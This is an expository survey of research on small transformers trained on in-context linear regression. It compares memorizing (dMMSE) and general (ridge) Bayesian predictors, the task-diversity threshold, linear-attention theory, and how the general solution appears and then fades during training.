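# General and memorizing solutions in transformers trained on in-context linear regression

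## In-context linear regression and its two ideal predictors

In-context linear regression is a test problem for neural networks. The network receives a list of inputs and outputs that follow one hidden linear rule, up to some noise, and must predict the output for a further input. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while it does this, so it has to infer the rule from the list. Researchers call this ability in-context learning. Large language models have it too. GPT-3, for example, can translate a French word after seeing a few others with their English translations. Researchers can write a formula for the best possible prediction in linear regression, but not for the best possible continuation of a page of English.

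The best formula for prediction depends on where the hidden rules come from. Ridge regression, a general method, is best if every list follows a new rule. If the rules come from a fixed, finite set, the best predictor is specialized to that set and does badly on other rules. Small transformers trained on a finite set end up close to one of these two predictors, and some approach the general one early in training and later move away from it. Researchers still disagree about why this happens.

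### The data and the training

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer on noiseless linear functions of 20 variables, drawing a new function for each list, about 32 million in all. Its error on unseen functions was close to that of least squares, the best method for that problem. In a side test, they drew the training functions from a fixed set, and 10,000 functions were enough to bring the error close to that of the unrestricted model. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, made the size of the set their main variable.

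In their setup a task is a vector $\mathbf{t}$ of $D$ numbers. To build one sequence, the experimenter picks a task and draws $K$ input vectors $x_1, \dots, x_K$, with every entry an independent draw from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). The output that belongs to $x_k$ is

$$y_k = \mathbf{t}^\top x_k + \varepsilon_k,$$

where $\varepsilon_k$ is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. All pairs in a sequence share the same task, and the task itself never appears in the sequence. Raventós and colleagues mostly used $D = 8$, $K = 16$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, kept the same $D$ and $K$ and halved the noise variance to 0.125. The noise-free part of an output has a variance of about 8 in both cases, so the outputs are mostly signal.

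A transformer is a neural network that passes a sequence of vectors, or tokens, through a stack of layers to produce another sequence of the same length. At every position in each layer, an attention step takes a weighted average of information from that position and earlier ones, with weights that depend on the contents of the vectors. A feed-forward step then passes the result through a small nonlinear network. Carroll and colleagues represented each $x_k$ and each $y_k$ as a separate token with $D+1$ entries, so sixteen pairs make 32 tokens. An input token contains a zero followed by the $D$ entries of $x_k$, and an output token contains $y_k$ followed by $D$ zeros. The first entry of the transformer's output vector at the position of $x_k$ is the prediction of $y_k$. Because attention excludes later positions, this prediction depends only on $x_k$ and the $k-1$ complete pairs before it,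 which together form the context. One pass through the network yields sixteen predictions, the first based on no example pairs and the last on fifteen.

Training needs a single number for how bad the predictions are, and that number is the loss. Here it is the squared error, averaged over the positions in the sequence and over the random draws:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\hat{y}_k - y_k\right)^2\right].$$

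Even a predictor that is given the true task could not bring $L$ below $\sigma^2$, because the noise in $y_k$ is unpredictable. In each training step, the computer generates a batch of sequences, computes the loss on them, and shifts all the weights slightly in a direction that should lower it. The standard run of Raventós and colleagues has 500,000 steps with 256 sequences each.

The experimenter varies the source of the tasks. With a finite task diversity $M$, the experimenter draws $M$ task vectors once, each from the $D$-dimensional standard Gaussian, and every training sequence uses one of them, picked uniformly at random. With unlimited diversity, every sequence gets a fresh vector from the same Gaussian. The inputs and noise are new for every sequence in both cases. Because no sequence repeats, "memorizing" here refers to learning the task vectors, which do recur when $M$ is finite.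 At $M = 64$, the standard run contains about two million sequences for each task vector. To test whether a model can handle other tasks, researchers measure its loss on sequences with tasks freshly drawn from the Gaussian. We call this the new-task loss, though many papers call it out-of-distribution loss.

### The best prediction is a posterior mean

Bayesian inference gives the best predictor for either source of tasks. It starts from a prior, the probability distribution over tasks before any pairs are observed. Each pair then shifts probability toward the tasks that make its output more likely. The posterior probability of a task is its prior probability multiplied by the likelihood of the observed outputs under that task, rescaled so that the probabilities of all tasks sum to one. The posterior mean is the average of all tasks, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

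Squared error singles out this average. Fix a context and suppose the predictor outputs some number $c$. Its expected squared error splits into two parts,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y_k - c)^2\right] = \operatorname{Var}(y_k) + \left(\mathbb{E}[y_k] - c\right)^2,$$

where the expectations and the variance are those given the context. No choice of $c$ affects the variance, and the remaining part vanishes only when $c$ equals the expected output. The noise has mean zero and the output is linear in the task, so the expected output is $\hat{\mathbf{t}}^\top x_k$, with $\hat{\mathbf{t}}$ the posterior mean of the task. The argument holds for each context separately, and hence for the loss as a whole. It also holds for any prior. Each task distribution has its own best predictor, and finding it only takes putting the right prior into the calculation.

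**The memorizing solution.** When the tasks come from the fixed stock $\mathbf{t}_1, \dots, \mathbf{t}_M$, the prior gives each of them probability $1/M$. The posterior mean is then the discrete minimum mean squared error predictor, dMMSE for short:

$$\hat{\mathbf{t}}^{\,\text{dMMSE}} = \frac{\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{-R_m/2\sigma^2}\,\mathbf{t}_m}{\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{-R_m/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad R_m = \sum_{i<k}\bigl(\mathbf{t}_m^\top x_i - y_i\bigr)^2.$$

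$R_m$ is the total squared error of task $m$ on the pairs in the context, and a task's weight falls exponentially as $R_m$ grows. With no pairs in the context, all the weights are equal, so the estimate is the average of the training tasks.

**The general solution.** When the tasks come from the standard Gaussian, the posterior density of a task is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert Y - X\mathbf{t}\rVert^2 - \frac{1}{2}\lVert \mathbf{t}\rVert^2\right),$$

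where the rows of $X$ are the inputs in the context and $Y$ holds their outputs. This is again a Gaussian, so its mean sits at its peak, the point where $\lVert Y - X\mathbf{t}\rVert^2 + \sigma^2\lVert\mathbf{t}\rVert^2$ is smallest. Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$\hat{\mathbf{t}}^{\,\text{ridge}} = \left(X^\top X + \sigma^2 I_D\right)^{-1} X^\top Y.$$

This is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared length of the estimated vector. The penalty pulls the estimate towards zero, the prior's mean, and the estimate is exactly zero when the context contains no pairs. If the entries of the tasks had variance $\tau^2$ instead of 1, the right penalty strength would be $\sigma^2/\tau^2$. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) states the standard result that no other model, linear or nonlinear, can do better than ridge regression with the right penalty.

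Transformers learn this predictor when trained on an unlimited supply of tasks. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, trained transformers on fresh Gaussian tasks at several settings of $\sigma^2$ and $\tau^2$, and compared the transformers' predictions with those of ridge regression at various penalties. At every setting, the Bayesian penalty gave the closest match.

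The dMMSE formula includes all $M$ training tasks, so a network that computes it exactly must store them in its weights in some form. The ridge formula doesn't depend on the training tasks or their number, so computing it doesn't require storing them.

### A worked example

Let $D = 1$, so each task is a single slope, and let the training tasks be $-1$ and $2$. The noise variance is 0.25, and the context contains one pair, $x = 1$ and $y = 1.5$.

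Ridge needs one division:

$$\hat{t}^{\,\text{ridge}} = \frac{1 \times 1.5}{1^2 + 0.25} = 1.2.$$

Least squares without a penalty would have given 1.5, and the penalty shrinks that by a fifth.

dMMSE weights each slope by how well it fits the observation. The slope $2$ gives an output of 2, which misses by 0.5, so its weight is $e^{-0.25/0.5} = e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$. The slope $-1$ misses by 2.5, so its weight is $e^{-6.25/0.5} = e^{-12.5} \approx 0.000004$. After rescaling the weights to sum to 1, the slope $2$ has 99.9994% of the weight and the estimate is 1.99998. One noisy observation is nearly enough to identify the slope because the only alternative fits so badly.

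Whether that is good depends on the true slope. The loss on the next prediction, averaged over the next input, exceeds the noise variance by the squared distance between the estimate and the true slope.

| True task | Excess loss of ridge (estimate 1.2) | Excess loss of dMMSE (estimate 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 2, a training task | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| 1.5, a new task | 0.09 | 0.25 |

On the training task, dMMSE is almost perfect and ridge is well off. On the new task, ridge is closer, but this does not hold for every new task. If the true slope had been 1.7, dMMSE would have had the lower excess loss, 0.09 against 0.25, because 1.7 is near a training task. Ridge is optimal on average when the slope is drawn from the standard Gaussian. In that case, the posterior after this one pair has mean 1.2 and variance 0.2. Averaged over that posterior, ridge's excess loss is 0.2, while that of an estimate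 of 2 is $0.2 + 0.8^2 = 0.84$.

More data helps the two predictors by different amounts. If the context contained the pair $(1, 1.5)$ sixteen times, ridge would rise to 1.48, while dMMSE would stay at 2 and put even more weight on it, because 2 is the closer of its two candidates to 1.5. If the true task were $2$ and all sixteen pairs were $(1, 2)$, ridge would reach 1.97 and the two predictors would nearly agree.

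### Early tokens and large task sets

This near-agreement is general, because on a sequence from a training task both estimates converge to the true task as pairs accumulate and outweigh either prior. The priors matter when there are few pairs relative to the dimension $D$. For example, three pairs in eight dimensions constrain the task in three directions and leave it free in the other five. Ridge's estimate is zero in those five directions, so even with negligible noise it misses about five eighths of the squared length of a typical task. dMMSE can do far better with the same three pairs because it only has to distinguish between $M$ known vectors. When $M$ is a few dozen, each pair rules out most of the remaining candidates. Once one task has nearly all the weight, dMMSE's estimate is close to that task in all eight coordinates.

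At least when $M$ is large, the two predictors start close together and differ more after the first few pairs. With no pairs, ridge estimates zero and dMMSE estimates the average of the training tasks, whose expected squared length is only $D/M$, or 0.125 for 64 tasks in eight dimensions. When Carroll and colleagues compared fully trained models position by position, on a task that all the training sets shared, they found that the loss varied most with $M$ over the first five predictions. They also consider averaging the loss over all positions an important design choice. On training tasks, a test on the last prediction alone would barely separate the two predictors, since many regression methods give the same answer by then. On new tasks, the difference persists with more context because dMMSE settles on a training task and stays there, as in the example with the slope of 1.5.

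Increasing $M$ also closes the gap between dMMSE and ridge. The training tasks are drawn from the Gaussian, so the sums in the dMMSE formula are sample averages that estimate the integrals defining the posterior mean under a Gaussian prior. By the law of large numbers, dMMSE therefore converges to ridge for any fixed context as $M$ goes to infinity. In the worked example, replacing the slopes $-1$ and $2$ with a million slopes drawn from the standard Gaussian would bring the dMMSE estimate very close to 1.2.

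dMMSE converges to ridge slowly in higher dimensions. Its average over the training tasks is accurate only if many of them have substantial posterior weight, but after a dozen pairs the posterior is so narrow that few or no training tasks fall inside it. The number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially with $D$. Even with $M = 2^{20}$ (about a million) training tasks, Raventós and colleagues found that the distance between the two predictors on new tasks grew markedly as they raised $D$ from 8 to 32. At any finite $M$, dMMSE has a lower training loss than ridge, though the advantage shrinks as $M$ grows, so a model that completely minimized its training loss would always match dMMSE.

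## The task-diversity threshold in fully trained models

In practice, transformers come close to dMMSE only when the number of training tasks, $M$, is fairly small. When $M$ is large enough, they come close to ridge instead. Raventós and colleagues measured the value of $M$ at which this change happens.

They trained a separate transformer from scratch for each of many values of $M$, all powers of two. Their base model has eight layers and a width of 128, meaning that each token is a vector of 128 numbers inside the network. A smaller model has four layers and a width of 64. The problem was the eight-dimensional one described above. After training, they tested each model on fresh sequences, some built from the training tasks and some from new tasks. They recorded the loss, and also how far the model's predictions $\hat{y}_k$ lay from those of ridge:

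$$\Delta_{\text{ridge}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{KD}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\hat{y}_k - \hat{y}_k^{\,\text{ridge}}\right)^2\right].$$

A second distance, $\Delta_{\text{dMMSE}}$, does the same for dMMSE. These distances reveal disagreements on individual inputs even between predictors with equal losses.

After the standard training run, models trained on up to about 64 tasks had nearly the same loss as dMMSE, doing very well on training tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of tasks rose above 64, the loss moved gradually from dMMSE's towards ridge's. Raventós and colleagues also tested the models on tasks along a path between two training tasks, where the midpoint is far from both. With 32 training tasks, the model did as badly at the midpoint as dMMSE. With 1,024 it did better than dMMSE but worse than ridge, and with 32,768 it did as well as ridge.

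### How more data reveals the threshold

These results come from a single amount of training, and they show a smooth change with no obvious threshold. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold by training on more data. They kept the number of steps at 500,000 and raised the batch size from 256 sequences to 512 and then 1,024, so that every task appeared two or four times as often. One would expect the extra training on the same tasks to bring every model closer to dMMSE.

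Below $2^{14}$ tasks (16,384), more data brought the base model's predictions closer to dMMSE. From $2^{15}$ tasks (32,768) upwards, more data brought them closer to ridge, on both training tasks and new ones. The task-diversity threshold is the value of $M$ at which the direction reverses. To locate it, Raventós and colleagues plotted the distance to ridge on new tasks against $M$ for two batch sizes and looked for where the curves cross. They cross between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ for the base model, and between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ for the small model.

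The batch size itself is not responsible. Doubling the number of steps at a batch size of 256 gave the same crossing point. Three sets of runs with the same total number of sequences, split into 250,000, 500,000 or a million steps, also produced models that behaved identically at every $M$.

A model trained on fewer tasks than the threshold can still be far from dMMSE. The base model with 1,024 tasks, for example, beats dMMSE on new tasks after the standard run, but more data would move it towards dMMSE. Researchers who measure the changeover at only one amount of training can therefore find it at a much lower $M$ than the threshold. Raventós and colleagues infer that with unlimited data per task the smooth change would become a sudden jump at the threshold. This is an extrapolation, since they increased the data by at most a factor of four for the base model and eight for the small one.

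The shift from the memorizing solution to the general one appears when comparing separately trained models with increasing $M$. During training at intermediate task diversity, a single model goes through the two solutions in the opposite order, starting with ridge and specializing later, as Carroll and colleagues describe.

The distances are also averages over tasks, so they can be the same whether a model has memorized half of its tasks or half-memorized all of them. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) measures memorization task by task in a related problem, where each task is a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend on the current one. With more than about $2^8$ chains, the models memorized only some of them. The memorized share fell gradually as the number of chains grew, and a linear extrapolation puts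 it at zero above roughly 5,000 chains.

### What moves the threshold

To vary the dimension $D$, Raventós and colleagues used a larger model, with 12 layers and a width of 256, so that it could match ridge regression in 32 dimensions. They gave it $2D$ example pairs and increased the noise with $D$ to keep the signal-to-noise ratio constant.

| Model | Dimension $D$ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Small (4 layers, width 64) | 8 | between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ |
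| Base (8 layers, width 128) | 8 | between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ |
| Large (12 layers, width 256) | 8 | about $2^{14}$ |
| Large | 16 | about $2^{15}$ |
| Large | 32 | about $2^{16}$ |

For the large model, the threshold is about 2,000 tasks per dimension in each case. It appears to grow linearly with dimension, though three points on a grid of powers of two are not enough to determine the exact form. The number of tasks dMMSE would need to resemble ridge grows exponentially, which is far faster. At $M = 2^{20}$ the transformers, unlike dMMSE, stayed about equally close to ridge in every dimension tested. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) also finds that higher-dimensional inputs require more tasks to reach a comparable loss on new tasks.

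Weight decay, a common technique that pulls a model's weights towards zero during training, lowers the threshold. When Raventós and colleagues increased the strength of weight decay over three orders of magnitude, the base model's threshold fell consistently. However, models above the threshold also ended up further from ridge, so their general solution was less accurate.

Larger models can have higher thresholds. Raventós and colleagues found that adding either width or layers to their small model raised the threshold. Adding width to their base model made no visible difference, and they did not vary its depth. They suggest that capacity still limits the small model but not the base model.

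The threshold does not require Gaussian-distributed tasks. Raventós and colleagues repeated the experiment with task entries from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Ridge is not the best predictor for new Laplace tasks, so they approximated the best predictor with a transformer trained on unlimited Laplace tasks. The threshold was again between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$.

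### Why ridge is a surprising place to end up

At any finite $M$, dMMSE has a lower training loss than ridge. Yet above the threshold, more training on the same finite set of tasks brings the model closer to ridge.

The result also limits a popular account of in-context learning, that a transformer performs Bayesian inference with its training distribution as the prior. This account fits models trained on few tasks well. Above the threshold, a model's predictions are still close to Bayesian inference, but the prior is the Gaussian from which the training tasks were drawn, even though the model was trained on only a finite sample of tasks from it.

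Perhaps the network can't store so many tasks, though a rough count doesn't settle this. In eight dimensions, $2^{15}$ task vectors contain about 260,000 numbers, while a standard transformer of the base model's size has around 1.6 million weights. But the network would also need some of those weights to compare the tasks with the context, and nobody knows how many a good approximation to dMMSE requires.

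Approximate storage of the training tasks doesn't explain how well the transformer does on new ones. Raventós and colleagues tested this with a smoothed version of dMMSE, in which they replaced each training task with a small Gaussian cloud centred on it. They chose the cloud width that gave the lowest new-task loss. From $2^{13}$ tasks upwards, the transformer's new-task loss was lower still. The small model's threshold also did not move in runs four times as long, which is evidence against insufficient training as an explanation.

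One practical consequence holds whatever the cause. Below the threshold, adding data without adding tasks makes a model worse at new tasks.

### An exact theory for linear attention

Part of this behaviour appears in a network simple enough to solve on paper. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, analysed a single attention layer with no feed-forward step. They also left out the softmax, the operation that normally makes the attention weights positive and makes them sum to one. They then dropped the weights that have no effect on the output, and set to zero another group that should vanish by symmetry. Given $K$ example pairs and a new input $x$, the remaining model predicts

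$$\hat{y} = x^\top\left(A\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} y_i x_i \;+\; b\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} y_i^2\right),$$

where training sets the $D \times D$ matrix $A$ and the vector $b$.

The model recovers the task from the examples mainly through the first sum. Since $y_i = \mathbf{t}^\top x_i + \varepsilon_i$, the average of $y_i x_i$ over a long context approaches the covariance matrix of the inputs times $\mathbf{t}$. If $A$ is close to the inverse of that matrix, multiplying the average by $A$ gives approximately $\mathbf{t}$.

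The prediction is linear in $A$ and $b$, so training the model is itself a regression problem, with $D^2 + D$ unknowns and an explicit solution. Lu and colleagues studied that solution as $D$ goes to infinity. The context length $K$ grows in proportion to $D$, because it takes about $D$ examples to determine a vector with $D$ entries. The number of training sequences $n$ grows like $D^2$, as the number of unknowns does. The task diversity $M$ grows like $D$, because estimating the covariance of the task distribution takes on the order of $D$ tasks. Random matrix theory then gives formulas for the loss, which agree closely with simulations in about 100 dimensions.

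To separate memorizing from generalizing, Lu and colleagues subtract the loss on training tasks from the loss on new tasks. For ridge this gap is zero. Write $\kappa = M/D$, and scale the outputs so that their noise-free part has variance 1. When the contexts are very long and the training set is very large, the gap is

$$g = \begin{cases} (1-\kappa)\left(1 + \dfrac{\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2}\,c\right) & \text{if } \kappa < 1, \\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } \kappa > 1, \end{cases}$$

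where $c$ is the fixed ratio of $n/D^2$ to $K/D$. The gap shrinks steadily as tasks are added and reaches zero at $M = D$.

When $M < D$, the $M$ random training tasks span only $M$ of the $D$ dimensions, so $1-\kappa$ is the fraction of dimensions they leave uncovered. A new task usually has components in those missing directions, which training did not require the model to learn. Once $M$ exceeds $D$, no direction is missing. With shorter contexts and smaller training sets, the gap has no sharp corner at $M = D$, but it still falls in proportion to $1/\kappa$ when $\kappa$ is large, much faster than dMMSE's gap.

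Linear attention cannot represent ridge regression exactly, because $A$ and $b$ in the formula for $\hat{y}$ are the same for every context, while ridge needs the inverse of $X^\top X + \sigma^2 I_D$, which changes with every context. The model can only approximate ridge, and does so best when the context is long. dMMSE is even harder for it to represent, because the formula has no way to pick the best-fitting task from a large set. The model mainly retains the directions that the training tasks occupy.

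For this reason, the transition at $M = D$ differs from the threshold in transformers. In eight dimensions it comes at 8 tasks, while the base transformer's threshold is about 2,000 times higher. With 1,000 tasks, linear attention is already general, but more data would still move the base transformer towards dMMSE. In both results, the required number of tasks grows linearly with dimension. But linear attention can't represent dMMSE, so the theory doesn't explain why a transformer moves towards dMMSE at 1,000 tasks and towards ridge at 30,000.

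Lu and colleagues also trained small nonlinear transformers with softmax attention and feed-forward steps, in 20, 40 and 80 dimensions. The gaps for the three dimensions nearly coincide when plotted against $M/D$, and they approach zero at a ratio somewhat below 1. This is far below the 2,000 tasks per dimension that Raventós and colleagues found, but the experiments measure different things. Lu and colleagues measured the gap for one fixed amount of data, not the direction in which more data would move the model. They also used far less data. With 20 tasks in 20 dimensions, their networks trained thousands of times on the same 4,000 sequences, 200 per task. At $2^{15}$ tasks, the standard run of Raventós and colleagues supplies about 3,900 sequences per task, all of them different.

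Lu and colleagues acknowledge that reusing data is a limitation, since developers of large language models mostly train on fresh text. One of their results, a spike in the loss when $n$ is close to the number of unknowns, probably depends on this reuse. They add that some steps of the derivation are plausible but not rigorous.

*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) extends the theory to outputs that are a nonlinear function of a single linear combination of the inputs. It compares a model with fixed features (a kernel learner) with one that learns its features. Training on more tasks narrows the accuracy gap between training and unseen tasks for both models, but the kernel learner becomes less accurate on its training tasks, while the feature learner mostly improves on unseen ones.

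### Directions and spread

In the linear theory, the number of tasks matters because more tasks cover more directions. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) define diversity by the directions covered rather than the number of tasks. They draw a new task vector for every sequence from a mixture of Gaussians, each concentrated on its own low-dimensional subspace. The subspaces all share some directions. No task recurs, so the model has no fixed list of tasks to memorize. The open question is which tasks it can handle outside the regions it was trained on.

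For linear attention, Kwon and colleagues prove that the trained model can handle any task in the combined span of the training subspaces, including tasks between the subspaces that have zero probability under the training distribution. For tasks outside the span, the error depends on their angle to it. Diversity also speeds up training. In-context learners often go through a long plateau in which the loss barely changes, and training on a mixture of overlapping subspaces shortens it compared with training on a single Gaussian over the same span. Kwon and colleagues observed the same speed-up in a GPT-2-type transformer.

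To generalize to new tasks, full transformers need more than training tasks that span the right space. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied how widely the training tasks were spread. They used ten-dimensional task vectors of length 1, all within an angle $\phi$ of one fixed direction. These vectors form a cap on a sphere, which becomes the whole sphere at $\phi = 180°$. They trained one model for each of twelve values of $\phi$, drawing a new task from the cap for every sequence, and then tested each model on tasks at every angle from the cap's centre.

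Without noise, models trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. With caps of about 120° or wider, the error was similar everywhere, even for tasks pointing almost directly away from the centre. Noise with a variance of 0.25 moved the transition to about 135°. Every cap spans all ten dimensions, so the span alone would not predict this transition.

The wide-cap models, like transformers above the threshold, depart from the best predictor for their training distribution. The best predictor for a cap averages over tasks in the cap, so its estimate can't reach the far side of the sphere, while the wide-cap transformer's can. Specialization helps the narrow-cap models beat ordinary least squares on tasks from the cap when the context has few examples.

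In ten dimensions, a cap of 120° covers about 94% of the sphere's surface, which makes the generalization less impressive because only a small region remains. In three dimensions, however, the same cap covers just 75%, and Goddard and colleagues found the transition near 120° there as well. The transition also stayed near that angle across models with two, three and ten layers. The threshold in the number of tasks, by contrast, rises with dimension and, in small models, with depth.

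The number of tasks and their spread interact. Goddard and colleagues trained another 480 models on 4 to 2,048 tasks drawn from caps of different widths. Models trained on too few tasks failed on new tasks even inside the cap. Those trained on many tasks from a narrow cap handled new tasks only inside it, while those trained on many tasks from a wide cap handled new tasks everywhere. Near the boundary of this last group, more tasks could partly make up for a narrower cap, and vice versa. All these results come from one length of training, much shorter than the standard run of Raventós and colleagues, so they don't show whether more data would push any of the models back towards specialization.

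### Task sets that change during training

A training set can also be diverse over time. In *Temporal Task Diversity*, Effiezal Aswadi, Britton and colleagues (2026) kept the number of tasks at any moment fixed at $M$ but changed the tasks during training. In one version, every task vector takes a small random step after each training step. These steps are designed so that each task's distribution stays standard Gaussian, which keeps the tasks from spreading out. In the other version, they replaced each task with a new one at random times, up to 999 times in a run.

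In both versions, the transition from dMMSE to ridge happened at a lower $M$ when the task set changed faster. For a changing set, dMMSE means the best predictor for the current tasks. The comparison covers $M$ up to 4,096 and uses fully trained models, so it locates the transition but not the point where the effect of more data reverses. Training was unstable when a very small set changed very fast, so Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues excluded a few runs.

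The total number of tasks could explain part of the effect. With $M = 32$ and 999 replacements each, a model is trained on 32,000 different tasks over the run, about as many as the base model's threshold for a fixed set. But the training set never contains more than 32 tasks at once, and the best predictor at any moment is still the dMMSE estimator over those 32.

A transformer can keep up with drifting tasks if they drift slowly enough. Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues evaluated models throughout training on 32 randomly drifting tasks, with one run for each drift speed. At a step size of $10^{-4}$, a task's correlation with its earlier value falls to about a third after 20,000 training steps. The model tracked the moving dMMSE for most of the run, so it kept replacing what it had memorized. At a step size of $10^{-3}$, the same loss of correlation takes only 2,000 steps, and the model's predictions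 shifted towards ridge. The models that ended near dMMSE had been close to it since early in training.

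## How the general solution appears and fades during training

A transformer trained on about a hundred fixed tasks can approach ridge before ending up close to dMMSE, a pattern called transient ridge. Researchers can't see this in the model's final predictions, so they test checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Early in training, the model gets better at new tasks until it is nearly as good as ridge. After that, it gets worse at new tasks and better at the training tasks.

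### Forgetting in an eight-layer model

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023) described the pattern in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* and called it "forgetting". They used the same regression problem, base model and standard run as Raventós and colleagues. They trained twenty models, one for each power of two from 2 to about a million tasks, and tracked each model's loss on training tasks and on new tasks throughout training. The models fall into four groups.

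| Training tasks $M$ | New-task loss during training | Closest predictor at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 8 | Never falls | dMMSE |
| 16 to 64 | Falls part of the way to ridge's loss, then rises | dMMSE |
| 128 to 2,048 | Falls to ridge's loss, then rises | Neither (in between) |
| 4,096 to about a million | Falls to ridge's loss and stays there | Ridge |

The pattern is clearest in the models with 128 to 2,048 tasks. When their new-task loss reaches its minimum, it equals their loss on training tasks. At that point the models predict no better on tasks that recur in training than on new ones, although dMMSE could use the recurrence to predict much better. Later the two losses separate. For the model with 256 tasks, Panwar and colleagues also compared the new-task loss at each context length with the losses of ridge and dMMSE. The model's loss matched ridge's at every length when the new-task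 loss was at its minimum, and was about midway between ridge's and dMMSE's by the end of training.

It is less clear whether models trained on 16 to 64 tasks forget the general solution. Panwar and colleagues say in the main text that these models do not, but in the appendix they describe the loss on new tasks falling and then rising for them too. Throughout training, these models have a higher loss on new tasks than on training tasks, so they never fully reach the general solution.

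Models trained on at least 4,096 tasks stay near ridge, though this is well below the threshold of $2^{14}$ to $2^{15}$ tasks that Raventós and colleagues found for the same architecture. The two results are compatible because the threshold depends on where a model would move with more data. Between 4,096 tasks and the threshold, the departure from ridge may be too small to see in the loss after the standard run.

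Panwar and colleagues also found forgetting when they changed the model size, the learning rate (which sets how far the weights move in each step), and whether the learning rate varied over the run. Larger models forgot more when trained on 256 to 2,048 tasks, but size had no consistent effect with 16 to 128 tasks. The researchers also trained models on 128 tasks in 3, 8 and 16 dimensions, adjusting the noise to keep the signal-to-noise ratio constant, and the final gap to ridge grew with the dimension.

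The pattern also appears when exact task vectors do not recur. In another problem, the output is a weighted sum of ten features, chosen from the 55 possible products of two entries of a ten-dimensional input. The experimenters fixed a list of feature sets before training but drew new weights for every sequence, so a model can memorize which features occur together, but not the functions themselves. There are about 29 billion possible feature sets, and the training lists contained between 10 and 5,000 of them. For some list lengths, the transformer first learned to handle feature sets outside the list and later lost some of that ability. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) finds both a memorizing and a generalizing predictor in linear regression, in a problem about drawing balls from urns, and in classification.

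Panwar and colleagues suggest that the model learns the simpler distribution first. A long list of task vectors has a lot of arbitrary detail, while the Gaussian is smooth, so the Gaussian may be easier to learn. A list of two to eight vectors is simpler still, which would explain why models trained on so few tasks never approach ridge. They present this as speculation and did not measure simplicity. They also contradict themselves, saying in one place that a task set becomes less simple as it grows and in another that sets of 4,096 or more tasks are simpler than sets of 16 to 2,048.

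They contrast forgetting with grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data first and generalizes much later.

### New-task loss measures the distance to ridge

A fall in new-task loss might seem to show only that a model is improving in some general way. In this problem it shows specifically that the model's predictions on new tasks are moving towards ridge's. Ridge's prediction is the expected output given the context when tasks come from the Gaussian. The earlier decomposition of the squared error therefore applies, with ridge's prediction in place of the expected output. Averaged over contexts and positions, it gives

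$$L_{\text{new}}(\text{model}) = L_{\text{new}}(\text{ridge}) + \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\hat{y}_k - \hat{y}_k^{\,\text{ridge}}\right)^2\right].$$

The new-task loss is the sum of ridge's loss, which is constant, and $D$ times the distance $\Delta_{\text{ridge}}$, measured on new tasks. The new-task loss and this distance therefore reach their minimum at the same step, apart from sampling error in the test set. A model can't match ridge's new-task loss while making different predictions.

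Raventós and colleagues plotted their small model's distance to ridge during training. With few tasks, the distance fell early in training and then rose as the model approached dMMSE. With many tasks, it kept falling. Each curve had the same general shape in runs of 500,000 and two million steps.

The equation doesn't describe how the model handles its training tasks during training. The model might have started to specialize on those tasks while still improving on new ones. Following the whole change also requires tracking the model's predictions on a task from the training set.

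### Twenty-four runs from one starting point

Carroll and colleagues did both, on a finer grid of task diversities. They trained 24 models, 23 with between 1 and 32,768 tasks and one with an unlimited supply. Each is a transformer with two layers, a width of 512 and 2.65 million weights. Training took 150,000 steps of 1,024 sequences, or about 154 million sequences, compared with 128 million in the standard run of Raventós and colleagues. The learning rate rose steadily for the first 50,000 steps, then stayed constant.

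All 24 models started from the same random weights. The task sets were nested, so a larger set contained all the tasks of a smaller one, and every finite set contained the same first task, the root task. Differences between the runs therefore can't be due to different starting weights or an entirely different draw of tasks. But with only one run for each $M$, the experiment doesn't measure how much the results would vary with other starting weights.

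Carroll and colleagues saved 2,203 checkpoints per run, at least one every 100 steps and more early in training. They tested each checkpoint on fixed sets of 512 sequences, including one set from the root task and one from new tasks. The critical time is the step at which the new-task loss, after light smoothing, is lowest.

| Training tasks $M$ | Critical time (steps) | Closest predictor at the end |
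|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | dMMSE |
| 4 | 40 | dMMSE |
| 6 | 1,360 | dMMSE |
| 8 | 1,860 | dMMSE |
| 16 | 2,570 | dMMSE |
| 32 | 3,180 | dMMSE |
| 46 | 3,300 | dMMSE |
| 64 | 9,200 | dMMSE |
| 90 | 12,540 | dMMSE |
| 128 | 14,700 | dMMSE |
| 182 | 24,900 | Neither (in between) |
| 256 | 29,700 | Neither (in between) |
| 362 | 28,300 | Ridge |
| 724 | 39,900 | Ridge |
| Unlimited | 150,000 | Ridge |

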